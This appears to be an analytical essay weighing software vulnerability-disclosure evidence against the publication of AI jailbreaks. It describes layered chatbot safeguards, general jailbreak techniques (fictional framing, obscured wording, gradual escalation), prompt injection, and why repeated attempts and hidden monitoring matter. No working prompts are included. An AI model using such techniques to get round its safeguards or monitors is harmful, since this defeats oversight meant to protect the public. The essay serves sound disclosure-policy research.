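# What attack data from software disclosures imply for publishing AI jailbreaks and other model flaws

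## What does it mean to publish a vulnerability in an AI model?

Vulnerability disclosure means telling others about a flaw that lets someone make a technical system do what its maker meant to prevent. It developed for ordinary software, where researchers, companies and governments have argued since about the end of the 1980s over how much to reveal, to whom and how soon. The same argument now extends to AI models, especially to jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to give help its safeguards should block.

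Keeping a flaw secret leaves users unaware of it and perhaps leaves it open to the next person who looks, but publishing it informs attackers at the same time as everyone else. For software, researchers can weigh that choice using two decades of attack counts. How far those counts apply to AI models depends partly on what publishing a flaw means for software and for AI models.

### From a software report to an installed patch

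Most of the vocabulary comes from CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017). CERT/CC is a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has passed reports between researchers and software makers since 1988. It defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy, written or unwritten. An exploit is software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect, which may be only to show that the vulnerability exists. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability.

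In software, coordinated disclosure works like this. Suppose a researcher finds a vulnerability in Windows 11 and reports it privately to Microsoft. Microsoft's engineers check the report, acknowledge it and tell her when they expect to release a patch. She agrees to publish nothing until then, a period called the embargo. During the embargo she may test the patch, and the two sides exchange drafts of their advisories. On the agreed date Microsoft releases the patch, and both sides publish advisories that describe the problem and how to get the fix. The flaw receives an entry in the CVE list, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and the US National Vulnerability Database adds details such as a severity score.

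CERT/CC itself describes this sequence as very idealised. Embargoes leak, and the risk grows with the number of parties and the length of the wait. A second researcher may find the same flaw independently. Evidence that attackers are already using the flaw is usually a strong reason to publish sooner.

The danger continues after publication day. Microsoft has repaired the product by then, but each computer running Windows 11 stays vulnerable until somebody installs the patch. Attackers can use this interval. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, notes that people can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or from the patch alone. The operator of an online service both makes the software and installs the fix, so one change can often protect most customers quickly.

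### The safeguards around a hosted chatbot

The best-known chatbots are hosted models, which run on the provider's servers, so the provider can change them for everyone at once. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot change the copies afterwards.

A hosted model usually has several safeguards because developers expect each one to fail sometimes. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the safeguards for Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026. The innermost layer is refusal training, which changes the model itself so that it declines dangerous requests. Around it are classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's outputs. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the system blocks it, notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

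Two more layers, monitoring and account controls, apply to users rather than single answers. Monitoring means searching past traffic for patterns of misuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives this as the company's reason for keeping customers' data for 30 days. Account controls restrict who can use a model at all. For example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

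Classifiers block some harmless requests and allow some harmful ones, and the developer chooses which error to tolerate more. Anthropic set Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this over-blocking a safety margin. It annoys legitimate users, but it also means that someone who gets a prompt past the classifiers may have obtained only routine debugging help.

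Kumari reports in *Explained*, a newspaper guide from November 2026, that in Anthropic's own test of an earlier system, classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 jailbreak prompts from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. About 440 of the prompts still worked.

### What a jailbreak gets past

A jailbreak gets past one or more of these layers. Kumari describes the common methods in general terms: presenting a forbidden request as fiction or professional work, obscuring its wording, or building up to it gradually over a long conversation. In software terms, the gap in the safeguards is the vulnerability and the prompt is the exploit. An improved classifier is like a patch, but users don't have to install it.

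The software definition of a vulnerability fits AI models only roughly. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out that the CVE programme counts something as a vulnerability only if exploiting it harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. Getting a chatbot to explain how to build a weapon does none of these, so it would not count. They propose the wider term "flaw", for any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of its design. They also observe that models make mistakes at some rate even when nobody is attacking them, so one bad answer proves little. And once a provider has changed a hosted model, they note, outsiders cannot reproduce the problem.

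Jailbreaks differ widely in how much they unlock. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works across a wide range of forbidden requests, though it may work on one company's model and fail on another's. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but expected that someone would eventually find one. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite work by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques.

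People also disagree about whether a given result is a jailbreak. When the hacker Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of Fable 5 discussing explosives and other sensitive subjects, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that they did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards. Anthropic, which built the safeguards, has an interest in a strict definition, while a hacker with an audience has an interest in a loose one, so any count of published jailbreaks depends on whose definition is used.

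Two other kinds of attack are often reported alongside jailbreaks. In one of them, prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model acts on them. The user is normally the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. Models vary widely in their resistance. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the safety company Gray Swan ran tests in 2026 in which it compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks 2.3 per cent of the time, and an open model from Nvidia 94.3 per cent of the time.

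Training-data extraction means getting a model to reproduce text it was trained on. It harms whoever wrote that text or appears in it. Cattell and colleagues recount that when *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, its evidence included ChatGPT reproducing *Times* articles word for word.

### How much to publish, and to whom

A vulnerability can be published to different degrees, and much of the disagreement about publication is over which degree is right. The degrees look similar for software flaws and jailbreaks.

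| What the finder publishes | Software | Jailbreak | What an attacker still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bare fact | A named product has a serious flaw | A named model has a universal jailbreak | Find it, knowing that it exists |
| A general description | The type of flaw and the part of the program it affects | The family of technique, without the wording | Work out the details |
| A working example | Proof-of-concept code | The full prompt | Copy it, perhaps adapt it |
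| An automated tool | A program that attacks many targets | A program that produces and tries prompts until one works | Run it |

CERT/CC usually stops at the second row. Its *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* explains that a coordinated disclosure typically leaves out critical details, such as the proof of concept, to slow attackers down. Barton-Cooper and Gleave draw nearly the same line for jailbreaks. They would let researchers describe their work at a high level once the developer has fixed the problem or a reasonable period has passed, but have them withhold full prompts and harmful outputs. These outputs have no close counterpart in software. A transcript in which a model gives real instructions for a weapon is dangerous to publish even if the prompt that produced it no longer works.

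Companies have begun to count how public a jailbreak is when they score its severity. Under a draft scale that Anthropic published in July 2026, a jailbreak gets the full mark for "discoverability" if it is already public, and zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released a similar draft in November. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the Forum's top score for ease of discovery goes to a technique that anyone can look up. On either scale, publication can make a jailbreak more severe by definition. It is sensible to assume that publication increases the danger when deciding what to fix first, but the scales are not evidence that attackers make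 more use of published jailbreaks.

Who receives a finding matters as much as how much detail it contains. In most schemes the developer is told first, because it can change the model. Other developers also have a claim to be told, since a technique that works on one model may work on theirs. Governments may want to test the finding or act on it. The public includes users deciding what to trust, researchers who could build on the work, and attackers. A finder can give each group a different level of detail, for instance the full prompt to the developer and a general description to everyone else. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many jailbreakers post their findings directly on X rather than sign the confidentiality terms that some reporting channels impose.

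Sometimes it is unclear which developer to notify. CERT/CC once issued a notice about a weakness in all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method for fitting machine-learning models. No single company was responsible for the flaw, and CERT/CC could not readily tell which products contained it, so the only practical option was to notify the public.

### The dispute over software disclosure

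In November 1988 a self-spreading program, the Morris worm, disabled large parts of the early internet. According to a history by FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, responders worked in isolation, duplicated work and produced conflicting solutions. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon set up the Computer Emergency Response Team on 14 November, according to Communications of the ACM. Its coordination centre became the usual intermediary between people who found flaws and the companies that had to fix them. Over the following decade, people argued about what to do with such findings. Some favoured secrecy because they thought publicising an unfixed flaw mainly helped attackers. Supporters of full disclosure wanted to publish everything, often with exploit code, because they believed that users had a right to protect themselves and that vendors fixed flaws faster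 under public pressure.

CERT/CC adopted a compromise in October 2000. CERT/CC (2000) announced that it would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for cases such as active exploitation. It would still not release exploit code, as ZDNet UK's *CERT to disclose software flaws* (2000) reported. One critic, Alan Paller, told Government Technology that 45 days of silence helps attackers because they do not need that long, and added that CERT could hardly satisfy both camps. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets the 45-day term. Coordinated disclosure has since become official advice. In July 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, with the National Security Agency and foreign partners, issued *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide to running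 such a programme.

Each camp's arguments about rights and duties rested on a prediction about attackers. Testing that prediction means comparing what happened after publication with what would have happened without it, since some attackers would have found the flaw anyway and others would have got the same help elsewhere. Because of this second group, both draft severity scales put a lot of weight on capability gain, meaning what a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond the tools already available.

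Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found it, would have rated as serious. A jailbreak that produces the same answer today rates zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw. Any estimate of the harm from publishing a flaw must also subtract the attacks that publication prevents by getting the flaw fixed sooner or warning people in time. The question is whether publication increases harm overall, and by how much.

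## What happened to attacks after software flaws were made public?

In most of the software data, attempts to exploit a flaw rose after the flaw became public. It is less clear how much of the rise publication caused. A large comparison of immediate and delayed publication found about the same total number of attacks under both. An "attack" in these studies usually means an attempt, whether or not it succeeded.

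### Attacks on decoy machines

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) studied traffic recordings from 14 honeypots running Windows, Linux and other systems, covering nine weeks between November 2002 and December 2003. Honeypots are decoy computers that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact, so almost any traffic that reaches them is suspicious. The researchers picked 328 vulnerabilities at random from a public database and searched the recordings for each one's attack signature, a traffic pattern that marks an attempt to use that flaw. For each week, they classed every flaw as secret (not yet public), published (public but without a patch) or patched.

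To estimate the effect of publication, they took the flaws that became public and measured how attacks on them changed. They then subtracted the change over the same period for flaws that were still secret, because attacks in general might have been rising anyway. They also ran a regression that compared each flaw with itself over time and adjusted for the week and for the honeypots' location. The two methods gave these changes in attacks per day:

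| Change in the flaw's status | Simple comparison | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| From secret to published, with no patch | +0.74 | +0.11 |
| From published to patched | −0.48 | +0.17 |
| From secret to published and patched together | +0.25 | +0.28 |

Both methods show more attacks after publication, with or without a patch. Their results differ on what happens when a patch is released for a flaw that is already public. When the researchers also accounted for the time since publication and since the patch, patching such a flaw reduced attacks, which is the finding they report.

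The directions of these effects are more reliable than their sizes. In one simulation from the final model, patching a known flaw prevented about 31 attacks per day. In another, meant to show a typical flaw, publication raised attacks only from about 5 per day to about 5.2. The estimates are unstable partly because only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks during the nine weeks, so the results depend almost entirely on those 44. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation, and they can't measure damage because they are decoys with nothing worth stealing.

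### Why a patch can attract attacks

A patch is supposed to stop attacks, so it seems odd that releasing one for a previously secret flaw would increase them. Arora and colleagues explain it with a simple model of an attacker's profit:

profit = ρkn(1 − θ) − C₀ − ck

An attacker launches k attacks at random computers. A share n of computers have the flaw, and a share θ of those already have the patch, so each attack succeeds with probability n(1 − θ). Each success is worth ρ to the attacker. The attacker pays a one-off cost C₀ to write or obtain the exploit, plus a small cost c per attack. The total number of attacks depends on how many attackers know about the flaw and how many of them find C₀ low enough to make attacking worthwhile.

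Releasing a patch for a secret flaw changes these quantities at different speeds. The number of attackers who know about the flaw jumps on the day of release. C₀ falls too, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. But θ rises only as users install the patch, which many had still not done weeks later.

Suppose a flaw affects a million computers and ten people know how to exploit it. Within a week of the vendor releasing a patch, 300,000 owners install it and a thousand people work out how to attack the remaining computers. Each attacker has fewer targets, but there are a hundred times as many attackers, so attacks rise. They fall later as more owners install the patch.

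When a flaw is already public, a patch reveals less to attackers because most interested attackers already know about the flaw, and some have an exploit. The patch then mainly protects computers, which fits the finding that patching a known flaw reduced attacks.

The timing of first attacks also suggests that patches contain information useful to attackers. On average, the first attack came 16 days after a flaw was published with a patch, and 40 days after a flaw was published without one. This evidence is not conclusive, since vendors may have been quickest to patch the flaws that attackers wanted most. But it is well established that patches can reveal how to exploit a flaw. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) cites work that had shown by 2008 that a program could generate exploits automatically from a patch.

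All of this depends on users being slow to install patches. If every computer received the patch at the moment of release, attackers could not use the information in it against those computers. Arora and colleagues likewise observe that attackers would have little reason to attack unless many users were going to delay.

### Before and after disclosure on real computers

Bilge and Dumitras, who worked at the antivirus company Symantec, used data from real computers instead of decoys to study zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before it becomes public. These attacks are hard to study because nobody knows at the time what to look for. But Symantec had kept a record of program files that 11 million consenting customers had downloaded since February 2008, including files that seemed harmless then.

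For each flaw that had since become public, the researchers used Symantec's descriptions of known malware to find which malicious programs exploited it. They took those programs' digital fingerprints from antivirus records and searched the old download records for matches. If a matching file had appeared on someone's computer before the flaw was disclosed, they counted a zero-day attack.

Researchers found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 for which no such early attacks had been reported. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before the flaw became public, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. For 15 of the 18 flaws, attackers had reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers studied. One exception was a Windows flaw used by the Stuxnet worm, for which malicious files had reached 1.5 million computers before disclosure in July 2010.

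After disclosure, the number of attacks on these flaws grew by a factor of 2 to 100,000, and the number of different malicious files exploiting them grew by a factor of 183 to 85,000. Bilge and Dumitras think it more likely that many new groups had put a proven exploit into their own malware than that attackers were merely repackaging the same files to avoid detection.

These multiples are large partly because the starting numbers were small. For four of the 18 flaws, attacks had reached only one computer in the sample before disclosure, so a few hundred later detections would be a several-hundred-fold increase. The result is good evidence that attacks often grow from a quiet campaign by a few people into mass use by many. We can't reliably estimate from it how much extra harm publication does on average, especially since the researchers chose flaws that attackers were already using.

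Before-and-after counts can also mislead for other reasons. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure but antivirus detections after it, and antivirus companies usually write the signatures needed for detection only once a flaw is known. A rise in attacks may also lead to disclosure, because somebody notices the attacks. Attackers who expect disclosure may hurry to use an exploit while it still works. In 2011, attackers sent the file they used against the security company RSA to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw became public. Publication and patch often arrive together, as they did for about 160 of the 328 flaws in the honeypot study, and a simple count cannot separate their effects. The data omit flaws that were never published, so none of these studies shows what would have happened under permanent secrecy. The number of attempts is also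 only a rough guide to harm. Cybersecurity News' *Hackers Launch 11.5 Million Attacks on CitrixBleed 2* reported 11.5 million attempts on a flaw in Citrix networking products after its disclosure in June 2025, but a little over 100 compromised organisations.

### Full disclosure against limited disclosure

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compares full disclosure with limited disclosure, also called coordinated disclosure. The flaw usually becomes public in both cases, so the paper compares how and when flaws are published. This is a better test than comparing publication with silence because it is much closer to the choice a researcher faces.

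Mitra and Ransbotham analyzed 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, according to their summary for LSE Business Review. These systems watch a firm's network and raise an alert when traffic matches a known kind of attack. Bhattacharya, in a seminar summary with the same title as the paper, adds that the alerts dated from 2006 and 2007 and came from clients of one security provider. Mitra and Ransbotham combined the alerts with details of each flaw from the US National Vulnerability Database. They used separate statistical models for how fast attacks spread from firm to firm, the chance that a previously unattacked firm would be attacked on a given day, and the total number of attacks.

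Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more firms. It also raised the daily risk of a first attack. But the total number of attacks on a flaw stayed about the same, because attacks started and ended sooner. This implies that each affected firm received fewer attacks on average.

A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows the pattern in the study. A flaw attracts 10,000 attempts whether disclosure is limited or full. The attempts might be spread over a year and 100 firms with limited disclosure, but over six months and 130 firms with full disclosure. A researcher who looked only at the first three months would conclude that full disclosure greatly increased attacks, while one who looked at the whole year would find no change in the total.

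An earlier version of the work, *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), also used data from 960 clients and reported slightly fewer total attacks under immediate disclosure. The two versions differ a little on volume, but neither found an increase, and both found that attacks spread sooner.

The researchers think attacks ended sooner because firms adopted countermeasures faster once the flaw was public, and attackers then moved on. This is plausible, but the alerts show only when attacks stopped, not why. Publication may also push vendors to release patches sooner, which would also end attacks sooner.

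Harm can change even if the total number of attacks does not. An attempt in the first week after publication is more likely to find an unpatched computer than one six months later, so earlier attacks could lead to more break-ins. But a shorter wave of attacks gives attackers less time to find the firms that never patch. Mitra and Ransbotham did not measure break-ins, and they declined to conclude that limited disclosure is better.

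They also found that full disclosure had a larger effect in periods when many other flaws were being reported. They suggest that attackers may deliberately target these periods because security staff are overworked. The effect could also arise without any planning by attackers, if overworked staff respond more slowly.

The study's main weakness is that nobody assigned flaws to full or limited disclosure at random. People who publish their findings immediately may choose different kinds of flaws, or may go public because a vendor ignored them, and the database records only some of these differences. The firms paid for professional monitoring, so they were probably better defended than most. The data are also about twenty years old.

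### Most flaws attract no recorded attack, and old exploits last

An attacker who learns about a new flaw still has to decide whether to use it. Allodi, Massacci and Williams, in *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model*, argue that many don't bother, because building a reliable exploit takes effort and the old one still works. In their model, an attacker already has exploits that reach some share of all computers. A new exploit is worth building only if it reaches enough additional computers to repay its cost. In a simplified version with one decision to make, the attacker puts off the new exploit indefinitely when

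C / (rN) > (δ / (λ + δ)) × Δθ

C is the cost of building the exploit, r is the average revenue per computer, and N is the number of computers. Δθ is the additional share of computers that the new exploit would reach. λ is the rate at which users become protected, and δ is how heavily the attacker discounts future income. If users protect themselves faster, λ rises, the right-hand side shrinks, and the new exploit becomes less attractive. If the attacker can already exploit the same version of the same program, Δθ is zero, and a second exploit is worth building only if it costs almost nothing.

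The researchers tested the idea on Symantec data from more than a million computers, with up to three years of attacks on each. For pairs of attacks on the same computer, they checked whether the later attack used the same flaw as the earlier one. The later attack was more likely to use a new flaw than the old one only when the two were more than two years apart. When they were 1,000 days apart, about 20 per cent still used the same exploit.

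The theory also predicts that mass attackers will rarely use two different flaws in the same version of a program. This mostly held, although the results for server software were mixed. Internet Explorer 7 was a clear exception, where attackers used two flaws that had become public 98 days apart. The researchers found that the exploit code for the two flaws was almost identical, so the second exploit had taken very little extra work. This exception fits the theory and suggests that attackers' preference for old exploits weakens when new ones are easy to make.

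Allodi and colleagues infer attackers' decisions from the attacks that Symantec detected, but some of those attacks may not reflect current decisions. A worm can keep spreading for years after its author has lost interest. Persistent attacks on an old flaw are therefore better evidence that old exploits stay dangerous than that attackers chose them over new ones.

A review of earlier research gives another reason to doubt that every published flaw leads to attacks. The risk to ordinary web users came from about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities then in public databases, or roughly 0.2 per cent. Criminals' attack tools contained at most 10 to 12 exploits each. Many organisations rely on technical severity scores to decide what to patch first, but these scores were poor predictors of which flaws attackers would use.

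The share of published flaws that are attacked depends heavily on how attacks are counted. In the honeypot study, 44 of 328 flaws, or about 13 per cent, attracted attacks, even though the researchers watched only 14 machines. They counted any matching attempt on a decoy, while the lower figure comes from research on attacks in the wild against web users. Neither method would catch a careful attack on a single company, so both figures are probably too low. Still, most published flaws in both datasets attracted no recorded attacks, so the average effect of publication must come from a minority of flaws.

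More recent evidence weakens the idea that attackers prefer old exploits. Risky Biz News' *Most of 2023's top exploited vulnerabilities were initially zero-days* (2024) describes a list, from CISA and foreign partner agencies, of the 15 vulnerabilities exploited most often in 2023. Attackers had used ten of the 15 before they became public, and new flaws dominated the list for the first time, whereas earlier editions had contained many old ones. All 15 flaws were in business software, while the Symantec data came largely from mass attacks on users' own computers. Old exploits may still be good enough for cheap mass attacks, while attackers who target companies now find it worthwhile to invest in new ones.

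### How soon exploitation begins

Security companies regularly publish figures for "time to exploit", which has become much shorter. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that Google's average was 63 days in 2018. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates an average of minus seven days. The figure is negative because Google counts from the patch's release, so an attack a week earlier counts as minus seven days.

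Rapid7 (2024), another security company, counts from disclosure instead and uses the median, the middle value when the delays are put in order. Its median has been below ten days every year since 2021. The two figures can't be compared directly, because a flaw may become public before it has a patch and because extreme values affect a mean much more than a median.

One extreme value can make the mean negative even when most attacks begin after the patch. If attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the mean is minus seven days. Exploitation may well routinely begin before a patch exists, as Google Cloud concludes from its figure, but the mean alone doesn't show it. Rapid7 has a more direct figure. In 2023, 53 per cent of the mass compromises it studied began with a zero-day, compared with 43 per cent in 2022 and 52 per cent in 2021.

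These averages also leave out the large majority of flaws, which nobody exploits. Mandiant (2026), Google's incident-response business, bases the metrics in *M-Trends 2026* on its own investigations of targeted attacks during 2025, which probably involved more skilled attackers than usual. A negative average therefore doesn't mean that attackers will use a typical new flaw before its patch arrives.

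If attackers were exploiting a flaw before anyone published it, publication did not cause those attacks, but it may help other attackers join in. In 2025 at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft SharePoint, a system for sharing documents within organisations, before a patch was available. According to Help Net Security, three more groups exploited it after patches came out in late July. Publication may have helped these later groups, but it cannot have helped the first two.

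### Patterns to look for in AI models

The software studies are old or partial, but they support five patterns that researchers could test on AI models:

1. Attempts increase soon after publication and decline later. A provider's logs should show few uses of a particular jailbreak before somebody publishes it, many in the days afterwards, and fewer as time passes. To test this, the provider has to search both periods with the same detection method, ideally by applying it to stored conversations.

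2. Immediate publication brings attacks forward and spreads them among more targets, with little change in the total. The test is to compare jailbreaks that finders published immediately with similar ones that they first reported in private. Researchers would need to count total attempts over many months, as well as the number of people who try the technique and the number of models they try it on.

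3. A fix gives attackers information, which they can use for as long as some targets remain unfixed. When a developer announces that it has blocked a technique, attempts should increase against other models with the same weakness.

4. Attackers keep a working exploit until it stops paying. Most misuse should then involve a small number of older jailbreaks, and people should switch mainly when a developer blocks the one they use. The Internet Explorer case suggests that this pattern will be weaker if a new jailbreak costs almost nothing to try.

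5. Most published flaws attract no recorded attacks. If a provider searched its records for every published jailbreak, it should find that most never appear in real misuse once it has excluded researchers' tests and people trying them out of curiosity.

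## Under what conditions do the software findings carry over to AI?

Publishing a flaw gives attackers and defenders the same information, so the result depends on which side can do more with it. The patterns in the software data should hold for AI models if attackers and defenders are in a similar position there. The main theories of when disclosure helps predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so they need some adapting to apply to jailbreaks.

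### Swire's model of disclosure

Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, began with two slogans that contradict each other. Computer-security experts say that there is no security through obscurity, while a slogan from the Second World War warned that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, argued that each can be right, depending on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. This gives four cases:

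| | Defenders gain little | Defenders gain a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers gain little** | Public domain: facts anyone can already look up | Open source: code that outside programmers check and improve |
| **Attackers gain a lot** | Military: the location of a minefield | Information sharing: one agency warning another about a threat |

Secrecy works for an army because the army knows who its defenders are and can order them to improve their defences. Disclosure helps more when many outsiders have to act and nobody can give them orders or contact only the friendly ones. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an earlier draft, uses Microsoft Outlook as an example. Thousands or even millions of people might have to install an Outlook patch, and Microsoft could hardly tell them all about the flaw without attackers finding out.

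A hosted model is much closer to the army. If a researcher finds a jailbreak for Claude, she can tell only Anthropic, which can change the model for every customer. Publishing the prompt would help attackers but wouldn't reach anyone else who can fix Claude. If the same prompt works on other companies' models, the case becomes one of information sharing, but she still needs to contact only a few developers. Open-weight models are more like Outlook, since nobody has a list of everyone who runs a copy. But telling these people helps only if they have a fix to install, and anyone who downloaded the model to misuse it won't install one.

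However, Swire's 2001 draft also argued that companies with market power and government agencies tend to keep more secret than is good for everyone else, and that openness can push them to improve their security. A later Swire article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separates the competitive motive for secrecy from the security motive. An AI developer may keep a jailbreak confidential to stop criminals from using it or to avoid putting off customers, and outsiders can't easily tell which. So the comparison with an army holds only if the developer fixes the flaws people report to it.

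### Repeated attempts and hidden defences

Swire also explained why secrecy often fails in computing. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who sees him fall will walk around it. How long a hidden defense works depends on how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt, and how easily they can tell each other. Secrecy protects firewalls poorly because a hacker can probe one thousands of times from home, learn from each attempt, and post the results.

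Hosted chatbots have much the same problem. A user can try many wordings with little effort, see which ones the model refuses, and publish one that works. Fable 5 notifies users when a classifier blocks them. If a fix stops 99 per cent of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a good fix may stop a particular prompt every time, but a low success rate per attempt can still give a persistent user a substantial chance of success.

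The provider has two advantages that the owner of a pit lacks. First, it can change its defences between attacks, so that what attackers learned earlier no longer applies. Swire recommended doing this unpredictably, although he warned that frequent changes can cause new faults and annoy legitimate users. Second, the provider can monitor users covertly. Attackers learn little about a hidden camera even after many attempts, and they learn similarly little about a provider's monitoring if the company closes accounts without explaining how it detected the misuse. By this reasoning, publishing how the monitoring works could do more lasting damage than publishing a prompt that the classifiers already block.

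These advantages disappear once an attacker has the model on his own computer. Aitel (2004), *Re: Security & Obscurity*, records a mailing list exchange in which Dave Aitel objected to Swire's ideas because an attacker can run any program as many times as he needs. Swire answered that this isn't true of a program running on someone else's system, where access may be limited. People can test open-weight models privately and without limit, as Aitel described. Swire's answer applies to hosted models, where each attempt leaves a record and the attacker may lose his account.

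Adam Shostack argued in *Swire on Disclosure* that defenders can't easily estimate how much attackers learn, and that guessing too low leads to bad decisions. He also doubted that anyone knew how well information circulates underground. Swire agreed that this is hard to estimate, but added that if attackers need only enough information to get started, there is less reason to withhold more. This matters a lot for jailbreaks because an attacker needs only one that works. If criminals already share a good one privately, publishing another may add almost nothing.

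### Shevlane and Dafoe on AI research

In February 2019 OpenAI declined to release the largest version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse. It called its gradual release an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from computer security. Critics also cited computer security, but to argue against the policy. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version, and one of them pointed out that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing.

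In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) examined whether the comparison between software and AI was sound. They considered whether attackers could use the published knowledge and whether they would have obtained it anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing about it from other attackers. The people who gain most from a publication are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. For defenders, the framework covers whether an effective solution exists and how hard it is to spread. For example, a company can change its own website in one step, while replacing the locks on every office building requires thousands of owners to act.

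"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (2020) concludes that software is unusually favourable to disclosure. Attackers can often find flaws themselves, while developers can often write a complete patch within weeks and distribute it automatically. Door locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys.

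Shevlane and Dafoe thought much AI misuse would be hard to fix, as the locks were, because it exploits social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. That fraud works because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that is hard to change. Detection software is of limited help because attackers can adapt to it. When researchers used a detector to filter fake news articles generated by the model Grover, the articles that got through were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

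The paper is slightly too optimistic about software, because releasing a patch can attract attacks on users who are slow to install it. It is also about publishing models and research, and the questions it asks have different answers for jailbreaks.

Attackers would probably have found simple jailbreaks even if no one had published them, since combining public techniques was enough to produce many of the universal jailbreaks that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe. But most criminals may be unable to find a jailbreak that took specialists months to find, and publishing it would give it to all of them.

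Novices could certainly use a published jailbreak, since copying a full prompt takes no more skill than typing. Swire observed in 2001 that "script kiddies", novices who follow someone else's instructions, often get stuck when one step fails. A novice with a jailbroken model can ask it what went wrong, but still has to act on the answer, and building a weapon requires materials and practical skill that no prompt supplies. These remaining obstacles may be larger than the one that publication removes.

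Defenders seem better placed than they were with GPT-2, because a provider that hosts its model can change it centrally. In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, this is the easiest kind of fix to spread. The fix may still be slow or incomplete, and if it fails, the remaining defences are often physical and social ones, which Shevlane and Dafoe thought would be hard to change.

Shevlane and Dafoe's argument is more disputable where it rejects a reason researchers often give for publishing, that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. They would have researchers ask instead which decision they want the whole field to take. That question is useful for setting a rule that universities and companies will follow, but not for estimating the harm from one publication, because attackers get the technique anyway if an anonymous hacker posts it on X a week later.

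### CSET's advice on machine-learning flaws

A different set of recommendations came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, argued that disclosure practices must change because flaws in machine-learning systems differ from ordinary software flaws in four ways:

- **They are harder to patch.** The winner of a competition to make an image classifier more secure reduced its accuracy from 79 to 62 per cent, and attacks still succeeded more than half the time. OpenAI left a known bug in GPT-3 because retraining the model would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.
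- **Many systems stay vulnerable.** The vendor knows about the flaw but can't fix it, or decides that the fix would cost too much. Protecting a system against one attack can also expose it to another.
- **A flaw may affect only one user.** A phone's face recognition adapts to its owner, so an image that fools one phone may not fool another.
- **Published exploits are less useful to attackers.** A pattern painted on a missile launcher might hide it from an image classifier in a laboratory, but fail if the camera gets one clear frame from another angle.

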